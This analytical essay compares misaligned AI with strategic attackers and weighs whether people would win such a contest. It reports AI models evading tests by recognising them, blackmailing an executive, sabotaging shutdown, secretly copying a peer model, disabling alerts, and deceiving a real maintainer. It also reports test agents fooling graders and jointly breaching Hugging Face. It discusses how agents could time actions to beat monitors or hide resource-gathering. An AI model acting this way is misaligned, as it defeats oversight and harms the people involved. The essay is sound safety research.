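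Brown and Cox make the same point about terrorists. An impatient attacker may accept a modest chance of success, while a patient one waits until success is almost certain. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, and an analyst can't estimate it from the defences alone.

An agent might also cause several safeguards to fail at once, for example by wording a report so that both the monitor and the reviewer take it for routine. Multiplying each safeguard's odds of failure, as doctors do with several drugs, gives the odds that all of them fail only if the agent can't tell when a safeguard is weak and the safeguards differ enough that one trick couldn't defeat them all.

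### What a passed test is worth

Developers often rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain misaligned goal, and that a model without the goal always passes the test, while a model with it passes one time in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it has the goal falls to about 1 percent.

Now suppose that a model with the goal recognises the test 80 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. Such a model passes 82 percent of the time, so a pass lowers the chance that the model has the goal only from 10 percent to a little over 8 percent. More tests of the same type would add little evidence, because the model would probably recognise those too.

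This calculation requires that models can recognise tests and that recognition changes what they do. There is good evidence for the first requirement. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. The study asked models directly whether they were looking at tests, and did not examine whether recognising a test changes how they act.

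Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar real programming work, according to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation, unprompted, in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of runs in real use.

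Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen think this depended on what the models thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test only approximately matched the real cases.

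Other results suggest the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

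Anthropic's audit of a related model, Mythos 5.2, found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

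Research on other models is mixed too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes robot control, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 percent of the others. Across all the models tested, however, suspecting a test did not seem to affect outcomes systematically.

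These findings show that a test score can be wrong in either direction, though not that any model has a hidden goal. A developer deciding whether to release a model should worry more about scores that are too good. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

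### An AI system is not a terrorist

A terrorist wants to do damage, so he looks for places where the defender has a lot to lose. An AI system with a misaligned goal may be indifferent to damage. The delivery agent would ignore an unlocked safe unless the contents helped it get parcels recorded as delivered. Critics could fairly say that a defender who treats such a system as an enemy will prepare for attacks that never come.

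This objection is correct about the two-site calculation, which assumes that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Suppose an AI system doesn't care about the losses but needs a file stored at site B. It will go to B however weak the defences at A are. If the defender knew this, she could put all 40 units on B and lose nothing, whereas she would lose 67 by equalising the sites. But if she put everything on B and the file was at A, she would lose 100. She needs to know what the system wants to take advantage of its indifference, and that is hard to establish for a trained model.

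Unlike a storm, a system that is indifferent to damage will still respond where a defence blocks its goal, and oversight is likely to block that goal. An agent with an unknown goal is more likely to respond to safeguards that limit its money or access, or that let people switch it off, than to a lock on something it has no use for. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models that had removed validation checks blocking their progress. In another case, an OpenAI agent disabled security alerts because it thought a user's order not to send Slack messages applied to them. This seems to have been a misunderstanding, not an attempt to escape oversight.

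Economic models of conflict don't have to assume that the attacker hates the defender. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the two value the same targets differently and let the attacker choose how much effort to make. They found that stronger defences can lead the attacker to try harder, to make up for a lower chance of success, or to reduce the effort, because the attack has become less worthwhile. If the shop checks more records, the agent might put more work into falsifying them, or it might find that delivering the parcels is now easier than faking the records. The shop could also encourage honest delivery by allowing more time for it. That might work well on a system that only wanted the parcels marked as delivered, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted to hurt the shop.

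A defender who is unsure what her opponent wants can use adversarial risk analysis. She lists what he might want and believe, gives each possibility a probability, and works out what he would do in each case. This gives her a probability for each of his actions. If his choice depends on what he expects her to do, she also has to model his reasoning about her, and perhaps his view of her reasoning about him. She stops when she has no more information to add. Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to several simple conflicts in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, and they reject the usual assumption in game theory that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs.

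One example from Rios and Rios Insua concerns undercover marshals on aircraft. A hijacking has a 10 percent chance of success with marshals on board and an 80 percent chance without them. With the values used for the possible outcomes, marshals are worth having if the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31 percent. The analyst estimates that chance by modelling two classes of terrorist, each with uncertain aims and beliefs. For an AI system, the possible aims might include carrying out the user's task, getting a high reward and staying in operation. The estimate will be unreliable if the system's real goal is missing from the list.

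### Using both methods together

PRA is the right method for hazards that don't respond to the defences, such as a disk failure or an outage on a courier's website. This holds even when the hazard comes from an agent with goals. If the delivery agent misreads an address, for example, and the mistake doesn't help it reach its goal, past error rates are a good guide to how often it will happen again. Strategic analysis is the right method when the system could detect a safeguard and would gain by getting past it.

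Often an analyst cannot tell which of these she is dealing with. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, combine the two methods by giving a probability q that the attacker is strategic. In its simplest form, with one attack certain to come, the quantity to minimise is

expected loss = q × (largest expected loss at any site) + (1 − q) × (average expected loss if chance decides)

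In the two-site example, putting the whole budget on B leads to a loss of 100 if the hazard is strategic and 50 if it is not. If q is the probability that the hazard is strategic, the expected loss is 50 + 50q. Equalising the sites leads to a loss of about 67 either way. The defender should therefore put everything on B if q is below one third and equalise if it is above. She can have good reason to plan for a strategic hazard even if she thinks the hazard is probably not strategic.

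Shan and Zhuang applied their model to 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. They assumed that each extra dollar spent on a city does less good than the one before, so the best plan changes gradually. In one case, an attacker who ignores the defences strikes only New York or Chicago, with equal probability. If the government is sure of facing this attacker, it should spend the whole budget on those two cities, with about $400 million for New York. If there is an 80 percent chance that the attacker is strategic, it should defend six cities and reduce New York's share to about $298 million.

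They also compared the losses from planning for the wrong type of attacker. In their main comparisons, planning for a strategic attacker was at least as good as planning for a non-strategic one if the probability of a non-strategic attacker was below 73 percent. When they varied the budget, this threshold was always above 58 percent, though they acknowledge it can fall below 50 percent in extreme cases. Their strategic attacker sees all the defences and values each city exactly as the government does, so these percentages do not apply to an indifferent AI system. The same reasoning can still be used for such a system, because it depends on how much would be lost through each mistake.

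A mixed analysis of the shop would assess each safeguard separately. The manager could use past frequencies for broken-down vans and misread addresses. For the delivery records, she should judge her checks by the hour when they are weakest rather than by their average, because the agent can choose when to act. She could make the calls at unpredictable times throughout the day, even if most of the known cases happened in the afternoon. She would also treat a good test result as weaker evidence about the records than about the addresses, since the agent might gain by hiding a falsified record but has no reason to hide an ordinary mistake.

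Some defences work against both types of hazard. A £50 limit on what the agent can spend without approval caps the loss whether it misunderstands a price or tries to bribe a courier, provided the agent cannot change the limit. Brown and Cox similarly advise governments to put less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into helping infrastructure keep working or recover quickly, whatever disrupts it.

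This advice is especially useful when the defender can't list all the possible attacks. In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker can investigate better than the defender but still has to choose between two plans she already knows about. A highly capable AI system might think of a plan that none of the defenders had considered, so they could not have given it a probability or a share of the budget.

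## Whether people would face a fair contest

People often beat burglars, invading armies and other opponents who respond to their defences, so a hazard that plans will not necessarily win. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, distinguished two kinds of opponent, which he named after devils. The Augustinian devil is disorder, or the measure of our own weakness. We may need all our resources to find out how it works, but once we have, it does not change to confuse us again. The Manichaean devil is determined to win. It bluffs, hides its policy, and changes that policy as soon as we show signs of discovering it.

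Wiener took nature to be the first kind. A physicist can spend as long as he likes on an experiment, because nature will not change its laws in response to his methods. His success therefore depends on his best moments, while a chess player's depends more on his worst, because an alert opponent can punish a single mistake. Wiener admitted that carelessness at critical moments kept spoiling his chess, though he had done effective work in science.

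This difference can be large, as two invented examples show. A researcher whose experiments each have a 1 percent chance of succeeding has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred experiments. A player who makes the right choice 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of making a hundred choices without a mistake.

Wiener also warned against the opposite error, in which a scientist approaches nature like a detective and wastes his effort looking for tricks that nobody is playing. The manager of the shop with the delivery agent would waste hers too if she saw a plot behind every misread address.

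### Four conditions

A contest is fair if four conditions hold:

- Ability: neither side regularly finds plans that the other could not have thought of.
- Information: each side knows about as much as the other about the situation and about its opponent.
- Resources: the two sides have comparable money, equipment and allies.
- Another try: a side that loses can learn from the loss and play again.

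People responsible for safety want a contest tilted heavily in their favour, not a fair one, and with earlier technologies they usually had that. When a boiler exploded, engineers studied the wreckage, and the next boiler did nothing to exploit whatever they had missed. Fritz Hager could type the same correction repeatedly until the Therac-25 failed, and the machine did not behave better because he was watching. The failures sometimes did terrible harm, but only people were making plans, and they could usually try again.

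War is different because the enemy also plans, but the enemy is human too. Wiener counted germs as a partial exception to nature's fairness, because they mutate. Nuclear weapons don't plan, but they come closest to denying people another try, because a large enough nuclear war might leave nobody to learn from it.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asked whether a creator can play a significant game against his own creature. An all-powerful creator would be certain to win, but an inventor's power is limited, so a machine he built may learn to beat him.

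### What would favour a capable AI

Speed is an observed advantage of AI systems, at least in work that happens inside a computer. At an event in Jerusalem in 2025, one home computer played up to 12 games of chess at once, taking a few seconds a move, against people who had 90 minutes each. The idea that speed would matter as much elsewhere is conjecture. The delivery agent may plan a van's route in a second, but driving it still takes an hour.

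Trained models are also already copied in practice. A model is a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run another copy, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. This does not show whether a system could spread against its owners' wishes and find enough hardware to stay running.

Developers already divide large jobs among many copies of a model, so some coordination among copies has been observed. But copies don't automatically share a goal. Two copies of a delivery agent, each trying to get its own parcel delivered by noon, might compete for the last free courier. The claim that many copies would keep to a common plan against people is conjecture.

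Programs have found unfamiliar strategies in games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes an April 2025 game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, two chess engines far stronger than any human. Leela gave up its queen, and Stockfish evaluated the position as almost certainly won. But Leela had built a fortress that Stockfish could not enter, and the game was drawn. The column adds that human players could easily see what Stockfish had missed, so even a superhuman player can have a blind spot that people don't share. The idea that an AI system could surprise people as badly in politics or war is conjecture.

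The most serious advantage misaligned systems would have is entirely conjectural, and no experiment can test it in advance. If people stop one system, someone may build another that may also try to take control, but people don't get another try if they permanently lose control.

### What favours people

People already choose how an AI system is trained, an advantage that armies don't have over their enemies. They can change the data and the rewards, and discard a model they don't like. But this control has limits, as the agent in the coin game learned the wrong goal even though its developers rewarded the right thing.

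Access to the system's internals gives people an advantage, though only part of this advantage has been observed. Researchers can read every number in a model, stop it halfway through a task, and run it from the same point ten thousand times with small changes. They understand much less about what the numbers mean. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that the model was aware of being tested, but it is conjecture that such methods would uncover a plan in a system more capable than the researchers.

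People also currently own the hardware that AI systems run on. Ownership would help less if a copy of a system were running somewhere unknown, or if hospitals and banks depended on the system so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. People have the advantage of numbers too, but eight billion people do not act together, and some would work for anyone who paid them, including an AI system.

Earlier models might help people against later ones, as a weaker program has already done in the board game Go. Researchers trained that program to search for weaknesses in another that could beat any professional. It was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it, but in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned its method and won 14 of 15 games against the stronger program without a computer's help. So a weaker system with good access to a stronger one can find a flaw in it. It is conjecture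 that weaker helpers could do this reliably against a system that was trying to mislead them.

### Chess with a piece missing

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so it roughly tests how far resources can make up for ability. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The blogger titotal tested this comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing the chess engine Stockfish. Based on their ratings, titotal had about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten by playing safely and exchanging pieces whenever possible. With only a rook removed, titotal needed about 50 games to win one. The grandmaster David Smerdon likewise reports in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he beat the engine Komodo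 5–1 in an odds match.

These engines were not designed to play from behind, and a program designed for it can do far better. In March 2024 an early version of a Leela bot played the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds, and Navara won six games, lost two and drew two. In December Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a version with a network trained for odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). A month later Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 at the same odds in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2, according to The Spectator, and then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

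The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run the bots, explained in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that if the bot searches too deeply, it rates every move as losing and picks the one that would last longest against a perfect opponent. With a shallower search, it plays moves that a human is likely to answer badly. Kaufman and his colleagues set the depth by testing the bot against programs that imitate human grandmasters. For knight odds they began with 20,000 positions a move and later raised the limit to 30,000, but for queen odds they used only 800.

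Exploiting people's mistakes is therefore a separate skill from playing the best moves. In titotal's games, Stockfish chose its moves as if its opponent were as good as itself. An AI system with an accurate understanding of its overseers might overcome a larger handicap than those games suggest.

*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time generally helps the weaker player, here the person, more than the one giving odds. Joel Benjamin, a former American champion, had an hour for each game, plus 30 seconds a move, and beat the bot at knight odds with two wins, one loss and five draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that at rook odds the bot performed at a rating of 2909 against leading grandmasters in blitz, but at 2321 against strong players who had 90 minutes. A player rated nearly 600 points above an opponent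 would normally score about 97 percent against them.

Even with 90 minutes, the players in Jerusalem won only five of the 31 games at rook odds, while the bot won 18. A later analysis with Stockfish found that every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Wiener's rule that a chess player's worst moments decide the game still applied, even with an advantage as large as a rook.

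With enough extra material, a person can eventually beat a stronger chess bot. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life reports needing about nine games to beat a bot that started without its bishops and knights. In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, managed it, by 20–14. These figures come mostly from volunteers playing fast games online, and the person who compiled the LeelaPieceOdds data suspects that they make the bot look stronger than it is.

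Chess differs from the real world in several ways, some of which would leave people worse off than they are in chess. Both chess players can see the whole board and know they are playing. No piece changes sides, and nobody invents a new one during the game. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. Xiong also had a losing record on his first day and recovered, which people could not do after a permanent loss of control.

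Other differences make chess too pessimistic a comparison. The prize rules excluded anyone suspected of using an engine, although a club player with Stockfish on a phone could probably have beaten the bot at knight odds. In a real conflict, people could use their own AI systems. The bot's opponents also had no access to its computer. When a Windows update restarted the computer and the bot forfeited a game, Kaufman left that game out of its record, but people would hope to stop a misaligned AI system by using their power as owners to shut down the machine it runs on.

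We therefore can't convert a rook into a number of soldiers or data centres. The games do show that greater ability can overcome a surprisingly large material disadvantage, but only up to a limit.

### The argument that people would lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose to a superintelligence, by which they mean a system much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. They expect it to have goals that nobody intended and reasons to take what people need. Their argument that people would lose has three parts.

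Those who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity argue in part that we can predict who will win without predicting how. An amateur who plays Stockfish on equal terms can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat her. In their view, the argument therefore holds even though nobody can describe a superintelligence's winning plan. They expect the plan to depend on things people don't yet understand, just as an Aztec who had never seen a gun could not have prepared for one.

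The system would not need an army or a body at the start. It could earn or steal money online and pay people to do physical work without their knowing who they worked for.

Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to do so, with no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot repair after launch.

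Odds chess weakens the first part. We can predict the winner without knowing the moves, but we need to look at the pieces as well as the players. Stockfish at full strength lost to an amateur who had an extra queen. A reader of titotal's essay answers that a superintelligence would hide the fight until it was sure of winning. This is a good reply, but it moves the contest to an earlier stage, when the system has to gather resources secretly while people inspect it and perhaps prepare to replace it. A system that expects its developers to retrain it next month may have to act on poor odds or give up its goal. I think Yudkowsky and Soares establish that people would probably lose to a superintelligence that was already free and well supplied, but not that one would reach that position.

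### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating the matter as a contest of intelligence. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they are not using the word to play down AI's importance. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but far more power because of their tools and institutions. On this view, we should compare an advanced AI system with people who have AI systems of their own, not with people working unaided. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as predicting that control will remain primarily with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

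Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can build defences, many of which engineers already use. Auditors can check what a system has done, and fail-safes can stop it when something goes wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires, so the delivery agent could book couriers but not edit the delivery record. Society can also become more resilient, so that it recovers from failures that get past the other defences.

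They also rely on delay. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new technology slowly, partly because regulators require it, and a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a strong answer to the fear that a system will misunderstand its orders, because such a system would misunderstand minor orders too, but a weaker answer to the fear that a system will behave well until it has the job it wants. The delay may also be shortest inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research before any customer sees it.

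*AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this does not make the technology normal. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, though for different reasons. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions the historical comparison. When machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brains too. It is also unclear whether people could stay in control, because supervising AI can remain a human job only while people understand what they are supervising or can trust the AI systems that help them.

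Narayanan and Kapoor did not set out to answer every such objection. *AI as Normal Technology* says it is stating a worldview, and it doesn't try to picture the world much further ahead because it rejects "fast takeoff", a sudden, rapid rise in AI's abilities. The pair published a companion guide in September 2025, and later that year they wrote an article with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI advancing extremely fast. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if developers built and deployed it soon. This concession narrows the dispute considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that such a system will arrive soon, but they now appear to agree that it would be a different kind of problem.

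Their defences and the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares therefore apply most clearly to different stages. While AI systems fail in ways that people survive, defenders can learn from each failure and tighten a system's access before a more capable one arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this and still say that the last step is different, because nobody can practise against a system stronger than any yet built. How different it is depends on how much more capable each new system is than the one before. If the steps are small, last year's defences and models should still be useful against this year's system. If one step is very large, people may face a system that none of their earlier experience prepared them for.

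## Whether present AI systems pursue goals of their own

The case for treating goal-pursuing systems as a separate danger depends on whether any exist. Language models in agent loops clearly work towards the tasks people give them, but it is harder to establish whether they also pursue ends that nobody gave them. Researchers have measured how models behave in simple tasks and have staged scenarios that tempt them to disobey. They also gained unplanned evidence in July 2026, when agents under test attacked real organisations and people on two occasions.

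### How hard models try

We would expect an agent that wants something to use its abilities to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models do this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and abilities towards a goal that someone has given it. A clumsy model that does its best therefore scores higher than a skilled one that slacks off. The score is

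GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that uses everything it has scores 1.

The tests took place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were typically off by about 10 percent. To estimate what a model was capable of, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could average 16.2 centimetres with full effort but in fact averages 15.9, it gains 0.9 of a possible 1.2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

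Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

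The more skilled models did not consistently show more effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building an arrangement that someone else had chosen, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore reflect either a weak goal or a second, competing one. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents that worked for days on a single problem in July 2026 were far more persistent.

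### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

If a model pursues the wrong goal, its failures should tend to point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, checked whether they do by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three agents each have to deliver parcels at noon. One is always 30 minutes late, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. Another is 30 minutes early half the time and 30 minutes late the other half. It is on time on average, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. The third is on time half the time and an hour late the other half, which gives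 it an incoherence of 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But on the same question, longer attempts were still more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

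Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally or less coherent on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

That forecast goes well beyond the evidence. A wrong answer in a science exam is weak evidence of what a model is trying to achieve, and an agent can pursue the same goal by different means. The shop's delivery agent might press a courier to tick the box on Monday and invent a neighbour's signature on Tuesday. An investigator who compared the wording of its messages would find it incoherent, even though the delivery record showed the same result every time. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the text of the answers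 varied, so those results can't show whether the model had a stable goal.

### Staged threats of replacement and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put sixteen models in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. Their instructions had given them a goal that the replacement would have obstructed. But most models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic removed the goal and said the successor would have the same aims. Anthropic suspected several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, a mistaken belief that the company needed the model to survive, and distrust of the set-up.

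Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would lead to their shutdown. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade then told the models that they must allow the shutdown, above every other instruction. Stricter wording mostly reduced the resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 percent of runs. Palisade considered a survival drive and unclear instructions as explanations, but thought they could not fully explain the resistance.

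Researchers at Google DeepMind gave more weight to unclear instructions as an explanation for the resistance. When they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test, they found that it often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle and raised the possibility that bypassing it was the real challenge. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also always complied when shutdown was due only after they had finished the problems. These results don't rule out a goal of self-preservation, but they show that any such goal was weaker than the models' tendency to follow a clear instruction. Since o3 had resisted shutdown under some of Palisade's strict prompts, small differences in wording evidently matter a good deal.

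Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind later extended this criticism to blackmail and other covert resistance, attributing such behavior largely to the wording of the prompts. *SchemeArena* (2026) also suggests that the prompt matters most. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of a goal, to between 74 and 81 percent in four models.

One recent result is harder to explain this way. A team led by Dawn Song at Berkeley gave models an ordinary task, during which they came across documents about another model. Some then falsified scores or secretly copied the other model to a different server, apparently to protect it. Song told Fortune that the prompt had not mentioned protecting anyone. In a second Fortune article (2026), the team suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect those they care about, or might be generally averse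 to harming other agents.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language. In the 1970s, psychologists reported that chimpanzees were combining signs into new phrases. One chimpanzee, Washoe, supposedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. But she may have been naming two things she saw, and when Herbert Terrace reviewed films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying scheming make some of the same mistakes: they rely on striking anecdotes, attribute human traits too readily and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for.

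Their criticism is fair when a transcript comes with no comparison. It applies much less to experiments that change one feature and count the results, as Google DeepMind's rerun of the shutdown test did. Such experiments can also strengthen the case that a model has a goal of its own, as Anthropic's did when most models still resorted to blackmail even though their instructions gave them no goal.

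### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its private records.

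*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents were trying to achieve. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw does not let anyone reach the data. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would study the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong route. OpenAI ran no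 such check, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in their answers. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the grader they expected.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. However, an AI system sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

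Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A few objected. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

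Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their task but would teach the others about the scoring. Many of these volunteers already expected to fail, so they had little to lose, and other agents sometimes pressured them. But one agent arranged to send the group information after its own run had ended, and noted that this would help its peers but not itself.

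The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 long transcripts. Around 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

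### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models had to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

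That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of the test environment.

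AISI says the agent did all this to complete the challenge and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the full explanation. Whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people is "uncertain", according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently.

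### Obedience, training, role-play or negligence

The simplest explanation is that the agents pursued an assigned task without regard to its limits. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", and Brookings made the same comparison. The explanation fits AISI's case well, because the institute had asked for a solution without saying that deceiving strangers was forbidden. It had not thought that models with safety training needed to be told.

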